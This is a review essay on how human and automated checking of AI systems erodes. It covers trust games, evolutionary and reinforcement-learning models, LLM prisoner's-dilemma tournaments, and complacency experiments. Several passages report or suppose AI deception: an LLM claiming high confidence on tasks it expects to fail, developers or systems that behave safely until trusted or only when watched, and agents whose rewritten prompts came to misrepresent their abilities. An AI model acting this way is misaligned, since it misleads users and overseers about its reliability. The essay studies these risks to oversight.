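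Users who check an AI's work protect everyone else, but they alone put in the effort. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each user can benefit from delegating without verification, but shared standards of knowledge decline if many do so. Hila argues that institutional norms and communication between users could prevent this decline by committing individuals to check more than they would choose to alone.

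The protection also depends on the developer treating all users alike. In the model, users and developers meet at random, and a developer can't offer safe AI only to users who check. This assumption is reasonable for a product that is the same for every user. But if an AI system could recognise the users who check, it could behave well with them and exploit the rest, so a minority who check would no longer protect the other users.

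### Developers that earn trust before exploiting it

The most serious gap in the model is that its unsafe developers are unsafe from the first round, so any user who checks catches them immediately, before TUA users start to trust anyone. How often TUA users check after their trial period therefore has no effect on unsafe developers, and these users would earn more if they stopped checking at that point. The model shows that a minority of users who put developers through a trial can restrain them, but it does not measure the value of the occasional checks that follow.

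The missing type is the deceiver (TUD) from Perret and colleagues' model. Suppose a developer is safe for three rounds and unsafe for the remaining seven. Against an AllA user, it averages 3.78 per round, 0.28 more than a safe developer earns. Against a TUA user who checks a quarter of the time, it gets away with about 3.5 unsafe rounds and averages 2.40. If every user is either TUA or AllA, safe development now needs the following shares of TUA users.

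| Unsafe developer | TUA users needed |
|---|---|
| Unsafe from the start | 11% |
| Unsafe after three rounds, TUA checks 25% of the time | 20% |
| Unsafe after three rounds, TUA checks 5% of the time | 74% |

A vigilant minority can still be enough, but only if its members keep checking fairly often. Unlike TUC, TUA also lets a developer regain trust after three more safe rounds, so a deceiver can try again.

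Other models allow more flexible conduct. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race among developers that are always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an AI agent that weighs present gain against its reputation. A user can do a task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay a smaller fee to delegate it to the agent. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. It receives the fee even if it fails, and the user sees how well it performs only if she delegates.

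Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-period game. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, so an agent that exaggerated its confidence would lose no reputation for honesty. An agent that cares little about the future always exaggerates. In some cases an agent may instead understate its confidence, so that the user doesn't delegate and never sees it fail.

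A large language model also played the agent and was told its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was told it would probably fail. Its reporting destroyed an estimated 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from its reports, so even a user who fully understood the agent's incentives couldn't recover that part. The user sees the result of every delegated task without any effort, so the game probably understates how much an agent could get away with when results are hard to check.

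### Users who rely on regulators

Users may not have to check developers themselves if they can see whether regulators do. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models populations of users, developers and regulators. Regulators receive funding of 4 whenever a user adopts AI, and they can either enforce safety rules at a cost or do nothing. In the basic version, regulators never gain by enforcing the rules, because they receive the same funding either way.

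The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. With an enforcement cost of 0.5, a net reward of 1.5 and universal adoption, regulators gain from enforcement only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Regulators therefore lose their incentive to enforce the rules once they have made unsafe development rare enough. From some starting points, the model cycles between enforcement and unsafe development while users continue to trust.

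In the second, users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record, so the regulator's funding depends on enforcement. This led to safe AI, enforcement and full adoption when enforcement cost 0.5, but failed when it cost 5, which is more than the funding that enforcement could secure. When unsafe AI still had some benefit, conditional trust reduced adoption at the higher cost, because users turned down products that would have helped them.

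However, users in the second version can only follow the regulator's record or refuse AI altogether. Because they can't adopt AI unconditionally, the model excludes the drift that would undermine its own solution. If every regulator enforces the rules and every developer is safe, a user who ignores the record earns as much as one who follows it. With an enforcement cost of 0.5, regulators would keep enforcing only while more than 12.5% of users followed the record. If reading the record took any effort, selection would push the share of users who follow it down towards 12.5%.

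*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, who can investigate developers or regulators and advise users. Investigating is worthwhile only if users follow the advice and it costs less than a commentator expects to lose by guessing. But here too, users either follow the advice or never adopt AI.

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users can adopt AI unconditionally, refuse it unconditionally, pay for media reports that are right 90% of the time, or follow free reports that are no more accurate than chance. The model has no fines, so universal adoption of safe AI is never stable if safety costs anything. This agrees with the condition v > c in the model of Bashir and colleagues.

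The result is a familiar cycle. Users who pay for good reports make safe development profitable. Users who adopt everything then replace them, because unconditional adopters don't pay for reports. Unsafe developers exploit these adopters until good reports are worth paying for again. In one example, a population that started with 50% safe developers kept cycling, while one that started with 45% ended with unsafe developers and no adoption. Of nearly 1.2 million starting states, 38.6% ended that way. Finite populations with mutation consistently escaped this state, so it may be less likely to last where people keep experimenting.

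In that example, if the other users adopt everything, about 63% of users have to pay for good reports before safe development earns more than unsafe development, against 11% in the model of Bashir and colleagues. The share is higher mainly because safety costs developers half of what they gain from an adoption, compared with an eighth in their model. How many users have to remain vigilant therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody has yet measured for real AI companies.

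*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) reports simulations of AI firms, users and governments from 64 starting states. The populations stabilized sooner when rewards and penalties were high, but regulation, accurate information and adoption occurred together only when rewards and penalties were balanced. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had two language models play the game of Alalawi and colleagues. In single-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o agents more trusting and Mistral Large agents less trusting. Because the two models responded in opposite ways, such agents are weak evidence for how actual users would respond to a regulator's record.

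Even a good record can lead users to trust an AI system for too long. In *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), users choose between an agent that seeks their approval and one that audits its own actions for harm, and they learn from each other's experiences. Once the self-auditing agent dominates, the community never switches back. This is a problem if the audit measures the wrong harms, or if the harm appears only after everyone has adopted the agent.

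## Simulations with learning agents and language models

In the evolutionary models, conditional cooperation fades because players copy one another and have no reason to copy TFT players over ALLC players. Many AI agents learn from their own rewards instead, but they might still lose their readiness to retaliate during a long period of cooperation. This depends on how an agent stores what it has learned and how further training affects responses it isn't using.

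### What happens to an unused response

The Q-learning users in the previous section kept one estimate for each whole strategy. In a repeated game, a Q-learner can instead keep a table with a row for each outcome of the last round. Each row holds two estimates of future reward, one for cooperating and one for defecting. After every move, the agent updates only the entry it has just used:

new estimate = old estimate + α(reward + γ × best estimate in the next row − old estimate)

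Here α is the learning rate and γ is the weight on future rewards. With the payoffs of the worked example (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and γ = 0.9, long experience with a defector brings the row for "I cooperated and my partner defected" to 10 for defecting and 9 for cooperating, so the agent retaliates. If the agent then moves to partners who never defect, it never returns to that row. The estimates are still 10 and 9 a million rounds later, and the agent would retaliate as readily as before.

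An agent that has never met a defector keeps the response to defection set by its programmer's initial table values, which may be a poor one. Two agents can therefore behave identically while everyone cooperates but respond differently to a defection, just like TFT and ALLC. If operators copy successful agents together with their tables, neutral drift returns.

Most Q-learners also make an occasional random move, so defections don't disappear. These stray defections can weaken an agent's tendency to retaliate. If a TFT partner defects by accident and the agent cooperates anyway, mutual cooperation resumes at once, which is worth 30 in total. If the agent retaliates, it earns 4 but then loses a round when the partner retaliates in turn, for a total of 28.3. After enough of these accidents, the agent learns to forgive. If an unconditional defector then replaces the partner, an agent with a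 learning rate of 0.05 keeps cooperating for 12 rounds after the first defection. In the simulations of Tkadlec and colleagues, experimentation protected conditional cooperators because some experimenters defected for a whole relationship, whereas the accidental defections here come from a partner who otherwise cooperates.

Larger agents use a neural network instead of the table, and the same weights determine the response to every situation. Training on one situation can then overwrite the response to another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights, b and w, can show this. The agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is b + w after the partner cooperates and b after the partner defects. With b = −3 and w = 6, it plays almost like TFT. If the agent is rewarded for cooperating more in peaceful rounds, each training step raises b and w by the same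 amount.

| Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|
| 95.3% | 5% |
| 99.3% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 27% |
| 99.99% | 50% |

Cooperation rises by less than five percentage points while forgiveness rises tenfold. Unlike neutral drift, this change has a direction. It also slows down, since each row of the table takes about seven times as long to reach as the one before. The change depends on how the network represents the partner's move. If the input is +1 for cooperation and −1 for defection, then z after a defection is b − w, so the increases in b and w cancel and the response to defection stays the same. In a network with millions of weights, it's hard to know in advance whether forgiveness will rise or stay the same.

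Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of moves directly and weight each situation by how often it comes up, so a defection that never happens provides no training signal. Many trainers add an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable moves. If the bonus covers every possible situation, it pushes an unused response to defection towards 50% cooperation, because no other reward opposes it. But training programs usually compute the bonus only for situations that came up, so it affects an unused response only through shared weights.

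Weight decay, another common addition, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights the agent isn't using. If rewards keep the agent cooperating about 95% of the time after the other player cooperates, weight decay eventually makes b and w equal. The agent then cooperates after 82% of defections in the first version of the small network, and after 50% in the version with +1 and −1.

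Whether an exploiter could profit from such an agent depends on the payoffs. In the worked example, a cooperator gives up 1 and the partner gains 3, so a player in an endless relationship can forgive up to two thirds of defections before its partner does better by defecting. Responding to defections at random would still deter defectors, but forgiving 82% of them would not. In the simulations of Tkadlec and colleagues, a cooperator gives up 70% of what the partner gains, and even random responses are far too lenient. These results follow from the update rules, and experiments are needed to measure how large the effects are in real training.

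### Experiments with reinforcement learners

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026) combines Q-learning with evolutionary selection. The agents use Q-tables, which they can pass on to the next generation, although the subtitle refers to deep reinforcement learning. Some strategies respond to both players' moves in the last two rounds. Those moves have 16 possible histories, so there are 65,536 such strategies. Two players who have been cooperating use only one of the 16 responses. Half of the strategies cooperate in that position, so 32,768 of them would behave identically as long as both players cooperated without mistakes. A longer memory gives an agent more ways to retaliate, but it also leaves more responses unused during cooperation.

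In the simulations, however, defections were frequent enough to keep those responses in use. Agents made the wrong move 2% of the time, so even a cooperative partner defected about once in 50 rounds, and a mutation rate of 5% kept adding new strategies to the population of 100. Cooperation settled at about 81% of moves, and strategies with a two-round memory made up 61% of the population. Cooperation broke down when mistakes exceeded about 15%.

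Li and colleagues also report that three of these strategies replaced a population of defectors in every trial, ten times as often as they would under neutral drift. Under drift, a strategy's chance of taking over equals its starting share, which implies that the newcomers started as a tenth of the population. Taking over from that share is much easier than it is for a lone TFT player. The test that matters here is the reverse, which would add defectors to a population that had been cooperating.

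Some learners choose their actions based on who the partner is. In one experiment in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), the Q-table has a row for each opponent but doesn't record the opponent's last move. Peace with one opponent therefore can't affect how the agent responds to another. But if a familiar partner starts to defect, the agent has only an outdated estimate of that partner until it has lost enough to correct it.

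Learning to retaliate can take longer than learning to exploit. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), agents choose their partners and use neural networks that take the opponent's identity into account. A defector could profit by learning to exploit a single victim, and could pick another when that victim started to retaliate. A cooperator needed more training because it had to learn to retaliate against every agent that defected. Exploiters therefore have a head start if retaliation has faded and agents have to learn it again.

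*Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Morozov and Feigel, 2026) reports the most optimistic result: high levels of cooperation among agents whose willingness to cooperate depends on features of the opponent, such as its appearance or pattern of behaviour. The agents need to recognise each other reliably over several encounters, but the model requires no kinship, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity. According to Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the simulations included populations of AI agents, and cooperative populations withstood defectors introduced by mutation.

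Defectors entered populations that were already cooperating, which few of the other simulations here allow. But they kept entering, so the populations had no long period without defectors in which to lose their defences. Cooperation wasn't guaranteed either. A figure in BFHU's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* follows two populations for 2,000 generations. One switches to almost complete cooperation and stays there, and the other collapses into selfishness. Recognition also protects an agent only if a partner's identity predicts its behaviour, so it would probably fail against a trust-based defector (TUD).

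### Language models in evolutionary tournaments

A deployed language model keeps the same weights from one conversation to the next, so a peaceful game doesn't train it. An agent built on the model can still change if its developer retrains the model, someone rewrites the prompt, the agent's memory changes, or the operator switches to another model. As in the neural-network case, if the new training material contains only cooperation, nothing in it maintains the model's response to defection. Memory can change much faster than that. Without any retraining, Yue's email agent lost its instruction to wait for approval when software shortened its working text.

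Tournaments test only the last of these routes, competition between models that don't change. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI and Google against ten classic strategies, including TFT, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Six tournaments began with two copies of each of the 12 players. Over five phases, all the players played each other, and the more successful ones gained copies while the others lost them. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Before each move, a model read the recent history of the match and the chance that the match would end after that round, then gave a reason for its choice. A seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and left out every classic strategy except a random player and a Bayesian one, which estimates the opponent's strategy from its moves.

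The next table gives the results for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Retaliates" means that a model defected immediately after it had cooperated and its partner had defected.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | GPT cooperates | Gemini cooperates | GPT retaliates | Gemini retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 85% | 85% | 97% |
| 25% | 87% | 77% | 82% | 98% |
| 75% | 96% | 2% | 83% | 100% |
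| 10%, random player added back each phase | 87% | 84% | 77% | 89% |
| 10%, tournament with Claude | 96% | 93% | 53% | 91% |

In long matches the two models cooperated about equally often, and GPT-4o mini finished with one more copy than Gemini. When matches lasted little more than a round, Gemini defected almost every time and grew from 2 copies to 16 of the 24, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini's play in the short-match tournament as pure, unconditional cooperation. Their figures don't quite support this, because the model retaliated in five cases out of six when it had the chance, though most matches ended before it did. It lost because it cooperated in the first round with partners it would hardly meet again, and TFT would have lost for the same reason.

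Claude 3 Haiku comes closer to cooperating unconditionally. It retaliated only 37% of the time, and after mutual defection it returned to cooperation 40% of the time. In matches with a 10% chance of ending after each round, a player that always defected would average about 3.3 points per round against Claude if it treated every partner this way, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The same player would average about 2.4 against GPT-4o mini and 1.9 against Gemini. These figures may exaggerate Claude's weakness, because a model that can see ten defections in a row would probably cooperate less than it does on average. The tournament didn't test this, because it included no player that always defects.

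It also couldn't test for drift, because the models stayed the same throughout and the reproduction rule had no randomness. The rule multiplied each player's number of copies by the square of its relative score and rounded the result, so players with equal scores kept equal numbers. In one tournament with a 25% chance of ending, the population didn't change. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium "sweet spot", but when a player has two copies, rounding keeps it at two for any score from about 13% below the average to 12% above it. They also ran each tournament only once.

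The models became more forgiving when the random player returned in every phase. GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rose from 16% to 23%, and Gemini's from 3% to 11%. This resembles how the Q-learner learns to overlook accidents, but the language models can't have learned it from phase to phase, because each match started with an empty history. They were probably responding to a different mix of opponents. That could also explain GPT-4o mini's lower rate of retaliation in the tournament with Claude.

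### Repeats with newer models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used newer models and a different method. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then turned them into computer programs. A population of 12 agents started with four of each attitude. More successful agents were more likely to be copied, and this continued until every agent had the same attitude. The table shows how 500 runs ended for each model under the plainest prompt. The last column comes from a version in which agents made the wrong move 10% of the time.

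| Model | Cooperative wins | Neutral wins | Aggressive wins | Aggressive wins with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 48% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 45% | 14% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53% | 45% | 2% | 14% |

Neutral drift predicts the even splits for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once the aggressive agents are gone, cooperative and neutral agents earn almost the same, so chance decides which attitude takes over. Zúñiga Bolívar counts ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt as favouring the cooperative attitude, but some of those results are closer to an even split.

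This drift didn't make the population vulnerable, because the cooperative strategies also retaliate. Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated only about 30% of the time against aggressive ones. Aggressive agents earned an average of 1.89 per round against them, while the cooperative strategies earned 2.98 with each other. In all twelve combinations without mistakes, aggressive strategies earned less against cooperative ones than the cooperative ones earned among themselves. Neutral drift leads to exploitation only if it reaches strategies that have stopped retaliating, and neither group here had stopped. Each agent also drew a new strategy from its group for every match, so an unusually forgiving program couldn't spread within a group. The runs ended as soon as one attitude had taken over, and no defectors arrived afterwards.

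Zúñiga Bolívar sees the same contrast between companies as Payne and Alloui-Cros did, with Google's models more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative. The evidence is fairly weak. The prompts told each model which attitude to adopt, so the results partly measure how well each model writes an aggressive strategy. Under the plainest prompt, with equal starting numbers and no mistakes, aggressive agents took over in only about 2% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same as for Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini. The evidence that Gemini is more aggressive comes mostly from the other two prompts, which disguised the game as a real situation or asked the model to criticise and improve its own strategy.

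Other tournaments suggest that the differences between models are real but provide little evidence about whether vigilance lasts. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) repeated each pairing of models and classic strategies 20 times, which gives firmer results than a single run. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that cooperation also differs among models from different Chinese laboratories. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) paired models with fixed strategies, but told the models that its prisoner's dilemma would last exactly ten rounds. Ten rounds allow only a short period of cooperation, and a known final round gives a model a reason to defect that has nothing to do with its partner.

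### Strategies passed on as text

Prompts and advice make copying possible again, because one agent can inherit another's instructions. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this in a reputation game. In each round, a donor could give part of its resources to a recipient, which received twice that amount. The donor could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and how much the agent it was then paired with had given before that. After 12 rounds, the more successful half of the 12 agents survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies and then wrote their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

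Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents who help everyone can take over and let free riders back in, but their results are only weak evidence of whether this happened. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative in three of five runs, and GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five. In several runs, Gemini 1.5 Flash became more cooperative and then had what Vallinder and Hughes call a "cooperation crash". An indirect invasion would produce this pattern, but so would a few new agents that happened to write stingier strategies, and the average resources plotted for each generation aren't enough to tell which happened.

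Vigilance increased between the two published Claude strategies, one from the first generation and one from the tenth. In the first, the donor gives the average of the last three donations in the recipient's chain. An agent that gives 40% of its resources therefore raises the next donation it receives by only a third of that, which is less than it gave even after the donation is doubled. If everyone used this strategy and had equal resources, an agent would do better by free riding. In the tenth generation, an agent that gives 62%, like everyone else, can expect a donation of 81%, while one that gives nothing can expect 25%. Giving now takes 62% of an agent's resources and brings back an extra 112% after doubling. Two strategies are thin evidence, but here the penalty for free riding became large enough to make giving the better choice. Selfish behaviour had not disappeared in the meantime,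 so the penalty never went unused for long.

Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that part of the change came from the way models rewrite advice. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, addressed this by adding a control without selection. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their prompts, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Under two payment rules, new agents with rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts replaced those that ran out of money. In the control, two random agents left each round, and their replacements' prompts came from randomly chosen agents. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. The averages over ten runs were as follows:

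| Rule | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens used | Original prompts with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

The last row shows neutral drift in prompts. Two thirds of the original prompts died out although none had any advantage. This is close to what chance alone predicts, which is about six survivors. But accuracy also rose in the control. With only ten runs, this could be luck, but the model may tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. If so, mutation changes prompts in a particular direction, and an instruction about how to respond to defection could become stricter or milder without selection.

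The charge for tokens had a stronger effect, similar to that of a monitoring cost. Showing the working used tokens, so prompts that suppressed it spread, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. One late prompt included the instruction "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". The agents didn't know the payment rule and received no feedback, so they weren't deliberately trying to save tokens. They also had no partners, so the experiment can't show what happens to retaliation. But checking another agent's work also uses tokens, so instructions to check would probably disappear in the same way if operators kept the cheapest prompts and seldom looked for errors.

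Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own prompts after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Exploiters can therefore arise within a population of language models even if no experimenter adds them.

### When users copy each other's choice of model

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. As in the tests by Zúñiga Bolívar, each model had written its strategies beforehand. Over 2,000 generations, users compared payoffs with a random peer and tended to copy whoever was doing better. In one of the three games, agents could contribute to a common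 fund, which doubled the money and shared it equally.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Own loss from contributing 1 to the common fund | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Users who chose to act for the group | 40% | 11% |
| Payoffs on a scale from worst (0%) to best (100%) | 65% | 4% |

In the other two games, selfish instructions also took over in groups of 64. This can happen even if agents stay vigilant, because an agent sees only how many others cooperated and can't punish one defector without withholding its contribution from everyone else. Many of the group-minded strategies were conditional. Gemini's were closest to contributing only if all three other players had just contributed, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to requiring only one other contributor. In a group of 64, neither rule penalizes a single agent enough for ceasing to contribute.

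Random changes also made about one user per generation switch between selfish and group-minded instructions, so selfish agents kept arriving and no long peace developed. The simulation also ruled out hidden drift because users could tell each other which model and instruction they used, but not the program the model had written. A user who copied a peer received a new program from the same collection, so no particular response to defection could pass from one user to another. If Willis and colleagues let users pass on the programs themselves, retaliation could drift, because a user who copies a program for its earnings has little reason to read the lines that deal with defection.

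## Experiments on how people check partners and automated systems

People in experiments check a partner less once the partner has behaved well, at least when checking costs them something. The most direct evidence comes from two trust games that Perret and colleagues cite to support treating trust as reduced checking. Neither game involves machines, but in both, researchers counted checks instead of asking players how much they trusted each other.

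### Paying to see what a partner did

In *Trust, but verify?* (2014), Goeschl and Jarke had 152 students play for money in fixed pairs for 12 rounds. In each round, the first player could take a safe option, which gave both players 15 tokens, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could share, which gave the first player 30 tokens and the second 25, or exploit, which gave the first player 5 and the second 50. The first player therefore earned more on average by trusting if the partner shared more than 40% of the time.

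In one version of the game, first players automatically saw what their partner had done. In another, they had to ask, but asking was free. In the third, looking cost 5 tokens, a third of what a first player gained when the partner shared. First players who didn't look never found out what had happened in that round, and second players never learned whether the first player had looked.

| | Automatic information | Free checks | Checks cost 5 tokens |
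|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the first player trusted | 64% | 69% | 71% |
| Trusting moves checked | All | 100% | 47% |
| Joint earnings per round, in tokens | 46.0 | 47.3 | 46.0 |
| First player's share, rounds 1–6 | 50% | 48% | 47% |
| First player's share, rounds 7–12 | 45% | 45% | 39% |

When looking was free, first players looked after all 233 of their trusting moves. When it cost 5 tokens, most of them still looked in the first round, but after round 5 trusting without looking was more common. First players cut back on looking only if they had seen their partner share early on. This is close to the strategy of a trust-based cooperator (TUC), which has a trial period followed by occasional checks.

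Second players in the paid version expected fewer checks as the game went on, and a significant number of them cheated in the second half. The first players' share of the earnings fell to 27% in round 11. Some of this drop is an ordinary end-of-game effect, since their share also fell by 3 to 5 percentage points in the other two versions, compared with 8 in the paid version. First players apparently didn't expect this, as their stated confidence in their partner was about the same in all three versions.

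Part of the decline in checking may have nothing to do with trust. The players knew when the game would end, and a check is useful only if there are rounds left in which to act on it. Suppose a first player would otherwise keep trusting without checking, and the partner may be someone who exploits in every round. Discovering such a partner saves 10 tokens in each remaining round, so with n rounds left after the current one, a 5-token check is worthwhile if the chance of having such a partner exceeds 1/(2n). This threshold is about 5% in round 1, 8% in round 6 and 50% in round 11. In round 12, the last round, a check is worthless. The approaching end can't explain why only players with well-behaved partners checked less, but a game with an uncertain ending would measure trust more cleanly.

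The other study, *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions* (Ma, Sanfey and Ma, 2020), looked at how people decide they have checked enough. On each of 240 trials, the 37 participants could keep €6 or invest it with a new trustee. The investment quadrupled, and the trustee then returned half or kept everything. Before deciding, participants could turn over up to 25 tiles, each showing whether the trustee had repaid an earlier investor. On some trials, each tile cost 5 cents.

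Participants turned over fewer tiles when tiles cost money. They also turned over fewer free tiles when they believed the trustee would find out, and many thought too much checking would put the trustee off. The rule that best fitted their choices was to keep turning over tiles until their uncertainty about the trustee fell to a tolerable level.

People who follow this rule stop checking sooner when the trustee has a perfect record. If uncertainty is the standard deviation of a person's estimate of how often the trustee repays, someone with no prior opinion starts at 0.29. Eight good results in a row reduce this to 0.09, while four good and four bad results reduce it only to 0.15. The rule works well for trustees whose habits are fixed, as they were in this experiment. But a trust-based defector (TUD) also has a perfect record until it defects, so people would stop checking it as quickly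 as they would stop checking an honest partner.

### Automation complacency

Psychologists have found a similar decline in checking among people who supervise machines. They call it automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to be working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures.

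Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level for some participants, and switched between the two levels every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine had variable reliability.

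When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable. In both this experiment and Goeschl and Jarke's game, people checked thoroughly when they gave up nothing to do so, and less when checking took attention from flying or cost them tokens. The result for variable reliability also fits the model of McNamara and colleagues, in which checking is worthwhile because partners differ.

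The flight experiment measured missed failures, so it doesn't show whether participants looked less often or looked without noticing. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that attention plays a central role. It reports that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a faulty decision aid or fail to act because the aid didn't alert them. Neither training nor instructions prevented that bias.

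### Why people miss rare errors

Even reviewers who examine every item miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect among people who label data for AI systems. When target items were more common, the labellers missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. In one condition where 10% of items were targets, the average labeller missed more than half of the targets.

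False alarms become rarer along with the targets. Tiredness or carelessness alone would give no particular reason to expect this, so it seems more likely that people demand stronger evidence before they flag something they seldom see.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that how suspicious items seem to the reviewer is normally distributed, and that faulty items seem on average two standard deviations more suspicious than sound ones. The reviewer flags everything above a cut-off. If a share e of the items is faulty, the cut-off that leads to the fewest mistakes is 1 + ((1/2) × ln((1 − e)/e)) standard deviations above the average sound item. The results are as follows.

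| Faulty items | Faulty items missed | Sound items flagged | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 2% | 7% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% | 1% |

The reviewer in the bottom row is as perceptive as the reviewer in the top row and makes far fewer mistakes overall, but misses nine out of ten faulty items. Accepting that many misses is sensible only if missing an error is no worse than raising a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the best cut-off at 10% prevalence is the same as the one at 50%, and the reviewer would miss only 16% of the faulty items.

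Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Groups of labellers mostly did better than individuals, but not in the condition where individuals missed more than half of the targets. If each reviewer independently misses 60% of errors, a majority vote of three misses 65% and a majority vote of nine misses 73%.

### Checking AI-written code and medical advice

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many said they check what AI tells them, for example by comparing its answers with other online sources. Experiments with planted errors measure how well such checks work.

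In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to do six Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the supplied tests, and in the last two it was wrong but passed them. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

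Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (those that passed the tests). Their success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions really performed. Practice may account for some of the improvement. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skilled Python programmers found more defects than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

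The order of the tasks seems to have mattered a great deal. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one task with correct code in between. This suggests that a single good result was enough to make them less careful. But the 11 cases come from only six people, and the extra time since the failure could also explain the difference.

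Most participants did some checking. Some ran generic tests that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A count of checks would therefore have overstated their vigilance. Yet one of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand described becoming less engaged: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Medical experiments show that checking can even make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

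Whether physicians resisted bad advice was strongly linked to how they judged the citations. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought none of the cited sources supported the AI kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source did support it kept their answer in only 8 of 23, even though they had still checked the evidence. However, the experiment didn't assign supportive citations at random, and physicians who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support for it.

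*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed patient messages that an AI had drafted. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the error was a false statement or an omission.

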